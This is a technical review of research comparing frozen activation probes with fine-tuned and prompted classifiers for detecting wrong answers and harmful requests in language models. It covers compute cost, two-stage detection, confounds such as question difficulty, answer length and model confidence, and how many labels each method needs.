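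The method of Mrykhin and Malykh also requires a second pass to keep the original answers, even though it leaves every weight frozen. Vectors at the start of the input change the activations of all the tokens that follow, and therefore the model's choice of words. Vectors placed only at the end would affect less of the computation, but that position gave the best results in just one of their nine combinations.

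## The case for leaving the model frozen

A fine-tuned detector that doesn't change the model's answers needs a second pass over every finished answer, which takes a lot of compute. A probe avoids this pass by reading activations that the model has already computed.

Comparing a probe with LoRA on the same model ignores this difference in cost. A fairer comparison for an operator with a fixed budget is between a probe on the large model that writes the answers and a fine-tuned classifier of the same cost, which will be a much smaller model. The large model's greater knowledge is then a legitimate advantage of the probe. If this view is correct, a separate classifier should need to cost far more than the probe to detect errors equally well.

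A probe needs far less computation than a language model. A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token it reads, so Llama-3.3-70B performs about 140 billion per token. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) estimates that a probe scoring every token from that model's activations performs 16,384 per token. This estimate is probably too low by a factor of two, because the probe multiplies each activation of 8,192 numbers by two lists of weights, but doubling it barely changes the comparison. A language model limited to 16,384 operations per token could have only about 8,000 weights, far too few to make sense of a sentence.

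To use a probe, the operator needs access to the model's activations, which companies that sell a model's answers over the internet rarely provide. Probing takes this little computation only when the probe checks text that the model has just read or written, because running the model over any other text takes the full 140 billion operations per token. Every model also needs its own probe, while a judge that reads text can check any model's answers.

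The best evidence on this trade-off concerns properties other than correctness, such as whether a request is dangerous.

### Probes against smaller classifiers

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognise high-stakes conversations, in which a model's reply could have serious consequences, as with medical or investment advice. GPT-4o wrote the roughly 8,000 training examples. The probes read layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B, and the best ones used all the tokens. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned every weight of four smaller models on the same examples. They also prompted six models, including Llama-3.3-70B, to classify the conversations without any fine-tuning.

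The six test sets were existing collections, including medical transcripts, social media posts about mental health and requests for harmful advice. Five contained natural text and one was synthetic. GPT-4o labeled these too, and human annotators agreed with its labels 87% of the time. The table shows which models had a higher average AUROC than the probes on Llama-3.3-70B.

| Model | Cost relative to the probe | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
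|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B | 120,000 | Worse than the probe | Worse than the probe |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 980,000 | Worse | Better |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.5 million | Worse | Worse |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3.3 million | Better | Not tested |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.5 million | Better | Not tested |

The probes therefore perform about as well as mid-sized classifiers with roughly a millionth of the compute. The comparison slightly favors the probes, though. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that they chose poor training settings for Gemma-3-12B, which did worse than the smaller Llama. The one mid-sized classifier without this problem beat the probes. It would add about 11% to the compute needed to run Llama-3.3-70B, an increase many operators could accept.

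McKenzie and colleagues didn't fine-tune the two largest models, for technical reasons, so their results can't show how far a probe on the 70B model falls short of fine-tuning that model. They did fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, which allows a same-model comparison. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an average AUROC of 0.887, a probe on the 70B model had 0.916, and the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scored higher than both. Fine-tuning the 8B model therefore raised AUROC more than moving the probe to a model almost nine times as large, which is consistent with LoRA outperforming linear probes on the same backbone.

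The larger prompted models also beat the probe, but the margin is unclear because the paper gives prompted Llama-3.3-70B an average AUROC of 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another. The gap matters most when false alarms must be rare. At a false positive rate of 1%, McKenzie and colleagues report that their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and prompted Llama-3.3-70B caught 55%. If 100 of 10,000 conversations are high-stakes, the probe catches 43 and the language model 55, and each raises 99 false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither is adequate as the only safeguard where a false alarm directly affects a user.

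Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report a similar trade-off at Google DeepMind. They trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. They combined false alarms and misses on their test sets into one error rate, weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Their selected probe had an error rate of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.21% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.71% for the smaller Flash-Lite. The probe cost over 10,000 times less than the language models.

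A single error rate doesn't show some differences between the detectors. The probe and Flash each missed 8.58% of short harmful requests, but the probe missed 26% of conversations that became harmful only after several turns, while Flash missed 14%.

Kramár and colleagues prompted the Gemini models but did not fine-tune them. They tried eight other prompts without much improvement, but a Gemini model fine-tuned on the probe's training data might still have done considerably better. Their probe is also nonlinear. It passes each activation through a small neural network and combines the tokens using ten sets of learned weights. A linear probe on the average activation had an error of 6.18%, mainly because it missed nearly all the attacks in very long prompts.

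### Retraining only the last layer

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, includes both kinds of comparison, with several detectors on one large model and four smaller classifiers. The task was to recognise prompts that seek help with biological weapons. The training data was about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. The large model was the largest in a family based on Claude 3 Sonnet. The classifiers were smaller members of the family, fine-tuned on the same kind of data, and cost about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much to run.

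Cunningham and colleagues measured performance only at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, because false alarms annoy ordinary users. They put these rates on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. The table compares detectors built on the main model with the smaller classifiers.

| Detector on the main model | Trained part | Extra cost | Performance |
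|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average activation | Linear readout | 0.1% | Below the 0.6% classifier |
| Probe on each token, with smoothed scores | Linear readout | 0.1% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Probe after an added question | Linear readout | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Retrained last layer after an added question | One layer | 4.25% | Close to the 25% classifier |
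| Fully fine-tuned model | All layers | 100% | Slightly above the retrained last layer |

Anthropic keeps the dimensions of its models secret, so the figures of 0.1% and 4.25% are only illustrative. Cunningham and colleagues also acknowledge that the smaller classifiers might improve with longer training or by learning to imitate a larger model.

An operator can retrain the last layer without changing the model's answers by keeping the original layer and training a copy of it. The layers below send their output to both the original, which predicts the next word, and the copy, which classifies the dialogue. LoRA matrices in the early layers would prevent this sharing. After the prompt, the shared layers also have to process a question about whether the dialogue contains harmful biological information, and this accounts for most of the extra computation.

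The retrained layer did much better than the probe that read an activation after the same question. Both relied on the same frozen layers, so those layers must have computed useful information that the probe couldn't extract. One likely reason is that a layer can collect information from every token in the prompt, while this probe reads a single activation.

The question seems to have helped less than the trained weights, at least for dangerous prompts. A probe that scored each token without the question did about as well as the probe that read the activation after it. Kapoor and colleagues' experiments had left open whether their fine-tuned detector did better because of the question or because of the adapted weights.

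When Cunningham and colleagues retrained the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of only the last one, any differences were within the variation between training runs. For this task, the lower layers of the frozen model already compute nearly everything that a fine-tuned classifier needs, so all but the last layer can stay frozen.

The retrained layer did far better than much smaller classifiers on the test's unfamiliar prompts, but its loss was similar to theirs on prompts like those in its training data. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this advantage to the larger backbone, which seems to have made the detector better at recognising new forms of harmful request.

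### From dangerous requests to wrong answers

A probe takes the same amount of compute whatever label it predicts, so the same compute calculations apply to error detection. An operator could also train a copy of the last layer to detect errors. It is less certain that the frozen layers would contain the information needed to detect them.

Danger and high stakes are largely visible in the text. McKenzie and colleagues' probe classed a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, but not after they removed the word "emergency". A chat model also has to recognise dangerous requests in order to refuse them, so its training pushes the layers to represent danger. Most wrong answers have no such visible signs in the text, and learning to refuse requests does not push the layers to represent them. Retraining one layer may therefore improve error detection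 less than it improved the detection of dangerous prompts.

In another respect, error detection may suit probes better, because a small classifier may be at a greater disadvantage in detecting errors than in detecting harmful requests. A classifier with a billion weights can learn what a request for a weapon looks like, but it can't recognise a wrong date in an obscure biography if it never learned the right one.

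Some direct evidence comes from best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes several solutions to a problem and a detector picks the one most likely to be right. The detector is usually a reward model, a language model fine-tuned to score solutions. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the reward model with a readout that computes two weighted sums from each token's activations at all layers. One sum scores the token, and the other determines how much that score counts in the average for the whole solution. The readout has at most 300,000 parameters.

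Guo and colleagues tested the readout by having it choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions per problem, using solutions by three models with 3 to 8 billion weights. On the competition problems of MATH, its choices were correct 57.5% of the time on average, compared with 52.9% for the best of six published reward models, which had about 7 to 13 billion weights. To make the comparison fairer, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned one of these reward models, EurusRM-7B, on solutions from their own experiments. Its accuracy barely improved on MATH, from 51.0% to 51.1%, but on the easier problems of GSM8K it rose from 84.8% to 88.4%, close to the readout's 89.0%.

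A larger backbone doesn't explain the readout's success on MATH, since the reward models were about as large as the models that wrote the solutions, or larger. The activations may contain evidence that is hard to recover from the text, but a better reward model might still have found it.

The case for freezing the model depends on comparing detectors that use similar amounts of compute, and *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) comes closer to doing that. Li and Zhu trained two small networks to judge Qwen3-1.7B's solutions to GSM8K problems. One had 2.1 million parameters and used activations from the end of each reasoning step, and the other had 2.6 million and used only the text. In separating right from wrong solutions to the same problem, the activation network had an AUROC of 0.714, and the text network had 0.519, barely better than guessing. Adding the text to the activations didn't help.

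The text network, however, was trained from scratch, so it had to learn everything about language and arithmetic from these solutions. A small pretrained model would have been a stronger baseline. Li and Zhu also compared their detector with a text classifier of 55 million parameters, and the detector did as well or better in 15 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. A reward model with 7 billion parameters did about as well as the detector on GSM8K and better on harder problems, but required about 100,000 times as much computation.

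Best-of-N sampling tests only whether a detector's scores are comparable among solutions to one problem, but a detector that flags single answers needs one threshold that works across all questions. In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to this by scoring individual reasoning steps from many problems. They trained their probe, a small transformer with fewer than 10 million parameters, on mathematics and compared it with reward models up to 810 times larger.

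Ni and colleagues measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is the share of flagged steps that are actually wrong, averaged over all levels of recall. Random guessing scored 0.129 on mathematics and 0.368 on a mixture of planning and general knowledge tasks. On steps written by Qwen3-8B, the probe scored 0.498 on mathematics and 0.667 on the other tasks. The reward model with the best overall average scored 0.514 and 0.595. This version of the probe was trained on labels that Qwen3-8B itself produced. A different model graded the test, so the probe's good results don't come from learning the test grader's tendencies.

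With the larger Qwen3-32B, the probe still scored slightly higher than the reward model on the other tasks (0.558 to 0.532) but much lower on mathematics (0.631 to 0.748). The whole shortfall comes from GSM8K, where the probe scored 0.535 and the reward model 0.930. The probe scored slightly higher on the two other mathematics datasets.

Ni and colleagues' probe ran 2.6 to 25 times faster than leading reward models. That speedup is useful, but much smaller than the difference in parameter counts would imply. Counting arithmetic operations gives factors of 100,000 or a million.

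All three studies compare a readout with a separate fine-tuned model and don't fine-tune the model that wrote the solutions, so they don't contradict the finding that LoRA does better than a readout on the same backbone. They show that, for mathematical reasoning, a readout that takes little compute can compete with separate classifiers of several billion weights.

### Two-stage detection

Probes are appealing mostly because they cost little to run. Joshua Engels, one of the researchers behind the Gemini probes, concedes that a language model is usually the better classifier. He makes exceptions for cases where cost is decisive, the model's own statements may be untrustworthy, a prompt fails to draw out information the model contains, or the model's stated confidence is unreliable. The last two can apply to factual errors. For example, *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues,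 2026) uses probes to find claims that a model may have hallucinated, then uses the probes' signal as a reward to train the model to correct them.

An operator doesn't have to choose between the two methods. In two-stage detection, a cheap detector scores everything and forwards only some cases to an expensive one. The average cost per case is

C = C₁ + f · C₂

where C₁ is the cost of the first stage, C₂ is the cost of the second, and f is the share of cases that the first stage forwards.

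This example uses the compute figures from Anthropic's experiment, with the fully fine-tuned model as the second stage (C₂ = 100). A probe uses 0.1. If it forwards 5% of prompts, the average compute per prompt is 0.1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.1, about a twentieth of what it takes to run the large classifier on every prompt. If the retrained last layer is the first stage and forwards the same share, the average is 4.25 + 5 = 9.25. It would have to forward only 0.85% of prompts to bring the average down to 5.1. The retrained layer is the more accurate first stage, but running it would use most of a small compute budget.

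Cunningham and colleagues found the same pattern. Using either a probe or a retrained layer as the first stage could cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. The retrained layer was generally better, but the probe was best when total compute had to stay below 5% of the large classifier's. Both worked better as first stages than the smaller fine-tuned classifiers across the range of compute levels.

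In one design, the first stage clears every prompt that scores below a threshold and forwards the rest to the second. McKenzie and colleagues instead forward the cases that score closest to the probe's median, where they expect it to be least certain, and average the two detectors' scores. When they sent 40% of conversations to the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the combination performed as well as running that model alone on all of them. Adding a fine-tuned model with a billion weights also improved the probe's results, even though that model alone did worse than the probe.

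This is possible because the two detectors make different mistakes. Ni and colleagues found something similar for reasoning errors. On MATH, one version of their probe scored 0.529 and a reward model scored 0.586, while a logistic regression that combined the two scores reached 0.613. They ran both detectors on every step, so the combination improves accuracy but doesn't save money.

Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds to accept the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high and forward the cases in between to a language model. Forwarding 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. However, the uncertainty ranges overlap. Kramár and colleagues also used the test results to find the best share to forward, which makes the combination look slightly better than it would on new data.

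Two-stage detection saves less when the detector is looking for errors. Dangerous requests are so rare that f is almost the same as the first stage's false positive rate. Errors are common, and a good first stage forwards most of them:

f = (share wrong × recall) + (share right × false positive rate)

In a set of 1,000 entities, 100 of them fabricated, Obeso and colleagues' linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B flags about 65 of the fabricated entities and 90 of the genuine ones. A second stage that looks up each flagged entity on the web would then make 155 checks instead of 1,000. If 400 of the entities were fabricated, it would make 318.

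The first stage also limits how many errors the system can find. Even a perfect web search would miss the 35% of fabrications that the probe had cleared. A lower threshold would send more of them to the search, but it would also send more genuine entities, so the probe would avoid fewer searches.

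## The case that both read difficulty, length and confidence

Advocates of fine-tuning and of frozen probes both treat a high AUROC as a sign that a detector recognises wrong answers. Sceptics reply that a detector can score well without assessing whether any answer is correct. It may have learned which questions the model tends to get wrong, how long the model's wrong answers tend to be, or how low the model's confidence was when it generated them. Each of these can be a surface correlate, a feature that accompanies errors in a dataset but doesn't make them errors.

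Suppose a model gets 80% of history questions and 40% of chemistry questions right, and a test has 100 of each. A detector that recognises only the subject gives every chemistry answer a higher error score than every history answer. Chemistry accounts for 60 of the 80 errors (75%) and 40 of the 120 correct answers (33%). When a detector gives only two different scores, its AUROC is

0.5 + (share of errors with the higher score − share of correct answers with the higher score) / 2

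The subject detector's AUROC here is 0.5 + (0.75 − 0.33)/2 = 0.71. Kapoor and colleagues' fine-tuned detector averaged 0.716 on exam questions in 57 subjects, so an AUROC of this size doesn't by itself show that a detector evaluates answers. On a test with only chemistry questions, the subject detector would give every answer the same score, and its AUROC would be 0.5.

Such a detector still has some use, because an operator who sends every chemistry answer to a human checker catches three quarters of the errors. But the detector can't choose between two answers to the same question, can't find the 20 wrong history answers, and stops working when the mix of questions changes.

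The same effect shows up in real data. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) describes linear probes trained to recognise answers that the supplied documents don't support, which is a different task from recognising incorrect answers. The test answers came from six models, whose rates of unsupported answers ranged from 9.3% to 55.8%. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.894 on all the answers together, but averaged 0.857 when tested on each model's answers separately. On the mixed test, a probe can score higher just by recognising text from the less reliable models.

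### Swapping the answers

Kapoor and colleagues tested how much of their fine-tuned detector's success came from the questions. They replaced every answer in the training data with an incorrect one, but kept the correctness label of the model's original answer. For example, if the model had correctly named Canberra as Australia's capital, the training data might pair "Sydney" with the label "correct". A detector trained on this data can learn which questions the model usually gets right, but not how a right answer differs from a wrong one.

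The LoRA detector trained on swapped answers did about as well as the frozen probe and clearly worse than the normal LoRA detector. A detector can therefore achieve much, but not all, of the normal LoRA detector's performance using the question alone.

In a second test, Kapoor and colleagues trained classifiers on sentence embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a single vector that reflects its meaning. They tried both sBERT, which is small and public, and a commercial embedding model from OpenAI. On open-ended questions, classifiers using either one did about as well as the frozen probe at predicting the errors of LLaMA-2 7B and Mistral 7B. An embedding model has no access to what either of these language models has learned, and one as small as sBERT is unlikely to recognise many wrong answers to exam questions, though it can easily recognise the topic.

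The frozen probe therefore did no better than detectors that probably rely on topic and difficulty. In this study, fine-tuning added the ability to judge the answer.

The probe may still pick up some evidence about the answer that the embeddings miss, because two detectors can have the same AUROC for different reasons. The probe also read only the last layer, and it did worst on open-ended questions. The swapped-answer test may also exaggerate the benefit of judging the answer. The detector was trained only on wrong answers, but the test included right ones, and this mismatch could account for part of its drop in performance. A detector given only the question in both training and testing would be a cleaner comparison.

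Another way to control for difficulty is to compare right and wrong answers to the same question. Li and Zhu did this with school mathematics problems, and their small network still reached an AUROC of 0.714 using a frozen model's activations. At least for mathematics, then, a frozen model's activations contain some information about the answer itself.

Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, found the same for computer programs. They studied six diffusion language models, which start from a partly blank text and revise many positions over several steps instead of writing one token at a time. Their probe measures how far an activation lies along the line from the average activation of failing programs to that of passing ones. When they compared only programs written for the same task, the probe's best AUROC ranged from about 0.68 to 0.82 across the models.

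Failing programs might still differ in style from passing ones, for instance by being longer or messier, so Miglani and colleagues made small edits, such as changing "<" to "<=", that can break a program while leaving its style almost unchanged. A probe on one of the models, DiffuCoder-7B, separated passing from failing versions with an AUROC of 0.670 on one set of tasks and 0.692 on another. Style can't explain these results, but confidence might, because a model may assign the broken version a lower probability than the working one.

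### Answer length

Wrong answers are often longer than right ones. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares length with several detectors that need no labels, on answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to three sets of factual questions. GPT-4o mini graded the answers. The table gives each score's average AUROC over the three sets.

| Score | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
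| Average length of ten sampled answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in the length of ten sampled answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Perplexity (how improbable the model found its own words) | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy (how much ten sampled answers differ in meaning) | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Eigenscore (how much the activations of ten sampled answers differ) | 0.747 | 0.694 |

For Mistral, the length of a single answer was as good a predictor as Eigenscore, which requires ten answers and access to the model's activations. Eigenscore also correlated strongly with length (0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral), so it may partly be measuring length.

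Length may predict errors partly because the study counted refusals as errors. A refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I don't have that information" is longer than most correct names or dates, and is easy to identify without a detector. Variation in length is also partly a measure of confidence, since a model that gives a different answer each time will usually vary the length too. The study shows that length is a strong baseline on such questions, but it doesn't show that probes rely on length, because it included no trained probes.

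A poor grader can make length more predictive than it should be. Many studies have graded answers with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. In *The Illusion of Progress*, answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the usual passing score on ROUGE, whether or not they were right. A probe trained on such labels would probably learn to rely on length, because long answers would be labeled "wrong". The choice of grader can also change a detector's apparent quality. On one question set, perplexity detected errors in Mistral's answers with an AUROC of 0.852 when the grader was ROUGE, but 0.584 when it was GPT-4o mini.

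Answer length explains little of the performance of at least one trained probe. Rathmayr and colleagues sorted the answers in their test into ten groups by length and compared unsupported answers only with supported ones in the same group. This lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.894 to 0.881. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.664 on the full test. It may matter more for some tasks than these overall figures suggest, since its AUROC was 0.712 on question answering but 0.515, close to guessing, on summaries.

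### The model's confidence

There is little reason to build a probe that only recovers a model's probabilities for its own words, because those probabilities are available without any training, labels or access to activations.

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, compared a linear probe with a confidence score on 500 trivia questions and seven models with between 117 million and 7 billion weights. The confidence score was the probability of the answer's tokens, adjusted for length. The probe did better for the two smallest models, but confidence did better for the other five, which had at least 410 million weights. For Qwen2.5-7B, confidence had an AUROC of 0.752 and the probe 0.671. The gap was largest for Pythia-6.9B. Roy and colleagues reported it as 0.157 in their text, but the scores in their results table (0.761 and 0.660) differ by 0.101.

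Roy and colleagues trained each probe on only about 400 answers. Each probe used an activation from just before the answer or from one of its first four tokens, while the confidence score used the whole answer. A probe on the last token might have done better. But they reported each probe's result from its best position, which slightly favours the probe.

Miglani and colleagues found little difference between their probe and the model's confidence. For DiffuCoder, the probe had an AUROC of 0.842, compared with 0.838 for a confidence score based on how evenly the model spread its probability over possible tokens. For Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes one token at a time, the probe had an AUROC of 0.677, compared with 0.703 for confidence. The DiffuCoder comparison used only 95 programs for 19 tasks, far too few to separate scores that close.

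Probes have a clearer advantage on long text. On long factual answers, Obeso and colleagues' linear probes beat the best score that uses no labels by 0.09 to 0.15, but on short trivia answers the smaller model's probe did slightly worse than that score.

In long text, the model divides its probability among many phrasings, as it does in open-ended exam answers, and also among the facts it could mention next. A true detail can therefore have a low probability because many other true details would have fit. This makes confidence a strong rival explanation of detector performance on short answers, but a weaker one on long text.

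The comparison on long text isn't quite fair, however, because Obeso and colleagues trained their probes on thousands of labeled answers but used no labels for the confidence scores. A small classifier trained on the same labels could have combined the probabilities of an entity's tokens with those of the surrounding words, and might have narrowed the performance gap.

### Confident, repeated errors

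A model can appear confident when it is wrong, for example by naming Sydney as Australia's capital every time it is asked. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call such mistakes self-consistent errors. They count an error as self-consistent if 15 further samples all have the same meaning as the model's original answer.

Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each pairing of four models (7 to 14 billion weights) with two question collections, one on trivia and one on science. Both sets included correct answers, but the errors in one were all self-consistent, while those in the other varied between samples. They trained a separate probe for each set, using a small neural network on the frozen model's activations. The table shows the range of AUROC over the eight pairings.

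| Detector | Varying errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Trained probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy often does worse than guessing on self-consistent errors. These errors are consistent by definition, while some correct answers vary, so the method often rates correct answers as more likely to be wrong.

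The probe lost between 0.06 and 0.14 on self-consistent errors, a sharp drop for a detector that is otherwise nearly perfect. This partly supports the sceptical view, because it suggests that some of the probe's success on ordinary errors comes from signs of doubt. But the probe still beat average token probability by at least 0.16 in every combination, so it must also use something other than the confidence reflected in token probabilities. Tan and colleagues did not control for the question, so the probe may have learned which topics attract common misconceptions.

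Probes may also do worse in practice than in these tests. Each probe was trained on the kind of error it had to detect. A normal training set mixes both kinds, so a probe could do well on it by learning mainly the easier one. Self-consistent errors are also likely to become a larger share of the total as models grow, because larger models in the Qwen2.5 and Llama families made far fewer varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones.

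### What the question reveals

Some detectors make their prediction before the model answers, so they can't use the answer. Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) detector, for example, did well on trivia from the question alone. Such a detector might have learned which questions are hard in general, or it might have found signs of whether this particular model can answer them. A classifier that sees only the question's text can help separate these explanations, because it has no access to the model's activations.

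Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, used such classifiers as baselines. One took the words of the question as input. Others used features such as the question's length and any year it mentioned, and some of these also used its subject or a difficulty category. Kazei trained linear probes on the activation of the last token before the answer and measured how many percentage points of accuracy they added to the best baseline.

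The main test had 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure facts and events after the model's training data ended. Qwen3-1.7B answered 62%, 33% and 19% of these correctly, respectively. The category alone is therefore enough to predict many errors, and ranking the questions by it gives an AUROC of 0.68, calculated from the published counts.

The probe on Qwen3-1.7B added 2.4 points to the best baseline. It added 3.0 points on questions about facts from before the cutoff, but did 2.5 points worse than the baseline on the obscure ones. All three differences are within the variation between test runs. The probe appeared to predict correctness, but for this model it provided little information beyond what was already in the question's text.

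The probe added much more for Llama 3.2 3B. On balanced samples from two other question sets, PopQA and TriviaQA, it added 24.9 and 21.3 points, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen3-1.7B. Llama refused many of these questions, and Kazei counted refusals as wrong, so the probe could have gained by predicting them. But without the refusals it still added 20.8 and 17.7 points. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since the probe added only 5.8 points on PopQA for the larger Qwen3-4B. Kazei suspects the cause is a stage in Llama's training that taught it to refuse questions it would otherwise get wrong, but the two model families differ in many other ways.

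Kazei acknowledges that the baselines may have been too weak. A classifier based on word counts can't identify an unfamiliar name as an obscure poet's, but one based on a good embedding model might. A better text classifier could eliminate part of Llama's 20 points.

Even if the whole margin is real, it shows only that Llama's activations reveal something about whether Llama will answer correctly. The probe couldn't have been judging an answer, because Llama hadn't given one yet. This information is still more useful than a measure of general difficulty, because two questions can look equally hard when the model knows the answer to only one of them. Sceptics are right that a probe can succeed without evaluating an answer, but wrong to assume that everything it then detects is visible in the question.

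### Detecting one error but not the next

A probe can also detect a real error but fail to predict a wrong answer. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave four models arithmetic problems with two to four steps, and ran one model both with and without extended reasoning. In some problems, they replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one, for example by adding 1 or multiplying it by 10, and trained linear probes to distinguish these corrupted problems from the originals.

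The probes did this almost perfectly, with AUROCs from 0.985 to 0.997. Their AUROC stayed above 0.91 on kinds of error left out of their training data, so they hadn't just memorised the signs of each kind. The best confidence measure reached only 0.694. But when Goel and colleagues used the same probes to predict which corrupted problems would end in failure, the AUROC was 0.47 to 0.53, no better than guessing.

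The activations may still contain information about failure. The probes had learned to detect corruption and were not trained to predict failure. They gave nearly every corrupted problem a high score, so the scores differed little between problems that ended well and those that ended badly. A probe trained on the final outcome might have found a different direction that predicts it.

Goel and colleagues also defined failure narrowly, counting a case only if the model got the problem right without the planted error and wrong with it. Problems that the model got wrong both times counted as non-failures, along with those it solved. Since the models solved only 23% to 31% of the original problems, few cases could count as failures, which makes the AUROC imprecise.

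The result still matters for anyone who uses a probe to monitor a model during a long task, because a high score may indicate an error earlier in the text without meaning that the next answer will be wrong. To predict wrong final answers, an operator has to train and test the probe on labels for final answers.

### Baselines for a fair comparison

Each alternative explanation needs its own control. A fine-tuned detector needs the same controls as a probe because it can learn surface correlates of error at least as easily.

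| Baseline or control | What else could explain a high score |
|---|---|
| A classifier trained on the question's text, subject and source | The detector recognises hard questions |
| The same detector, trained and tested before the answer begins | The detector predicts whether the model knows the answer |
| Right and wrong answers to the same question | Any difference between questions |
| Answer length alone, and comparisons among answers of similar length | The detector recognises long answers |
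| Token probabilities and agreement among sampled answers | The detector recognises doubt |
| A classifier trained on embeddings of the question and answer | The detector relies on general features of the text |
| A test without refusals | The detector recognises refusals |

A detector can beat every baseline separately by combining several weak signals. Suppose a score based on the question has an AUROC of 0.71 and one based on confidence has 0.75. If both scores are normally distributed and independent among right answers and among wrong ones, their best combination has an AUROC of about 0.81. A probe with an AUROC of 0.80 would therefore beat both baselines, but it could be using only these two signals.

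A stricter test is to train one classifier on all the simple features, using the same labels as the detector, and then add the detector's score as a feature. If predictions on new answers improve, the detector's score contains information that the simple features lack. If predictions also improve when comparing answers to the same question, the question's difficulty can't explain the improvement.

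## How many labelled examples each method needs

Every detector and most of the baselines need graded answers to train on. Grading is cheap when a program can check answers against a reference list, but expensive when a doctor or lawyer has to read each one. In that case, a detector that works with a few hundred labels may be more useful than one that needs 20,000 to reach a slightly higher AUROC.

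Judging by parameter counts, probes should perform better when labels are scarce, and fine-tuned classifiers when labels are plentiful. Fine-tuning with LoRA typically trains about a thousand times as many parameters as a linear probe has. A detector with more parameters can fit more accidental patterns, so it should need more examples to rule them out.

### Parameters and labels

Even a linear probe often has more parameters than the training set has labels. If each activation vector h contains 4,096 numbers, the probe has 4,097 parameters: 4,096 weights w and a bias b. With 4,097 graded answers, requiring w · h + b to equal 1 for every error and −1 for every correct answer gives 4,097 linear equations in 4,097 unknowns. Whatever the labels are, these equations have a solution whenever the activation vectors are in general position, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others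 with weights that add up to 1. The probe can therefore reach 100% training accuracy even if the labels are coin tosses. With 8,194 answers, a linear probe can still fit half of all possible labelings.

Perfect training accuracy is not evidence that a probe or adapter has learned anything useful. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Adaptation* (2025), LoRA adapters reached 100% training accuracy on sets of 8 to 128 examples, but their test accuracy still depended on the number of training examples.

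The result depends on which of the many perfect solutions training picks. The penalty on the probe's weights favors a short weight vector w, which can separate errors from correct answers only along directions in which the two groups lie far apart. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) argues that hallucinated and genuine text differ mainly in their average activation, and that logistic regression with this penalty therefore makes much of the complexity of newer probes unnecessary.

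If that is right, a probe only has to estimate the difference between two averages. Suppose the activations vary independently in k directions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and the averages for right and wrong answers are a distance δ apart. A probe that points from one estimated average to the other has

AUROC ≈ Φ( δ² / √(2(δ² + k/n₁ + k/n₀)) )

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of wrong and right answers in the training set and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The terms k/n₁ and k/n₀ are the noise in the two estimated averages. The table uses δ = 2, for which the AUROC can't exceed 0.92, and equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

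| Labels | AUROC if activations vary in 4,096 directions | AUROC if they vary in 50 directions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 10,000 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

The probe can have the same 4,097 parameters in both columns. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which helps explain why probes often learn from fewer labels than they have parameters.

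*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tests an extreme case of having more features than labels. It trained a probe with 49,164 features, taken from the activations of four layers of Llama-3.3-70B, on about 400 examples from HaluBench, a set of answers labelled for hallucination. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.915 on the remaining examples. One of the paper's tables implies that a comparison of the wording alone scored 0.771, so the probe's result may not be due entirely to the activations. The dataset mattered far more than the ratio of parameters to labels, since none of the paper's 22 detectors scored above 0.57 on RAGTruth, again with about 400 training examples.

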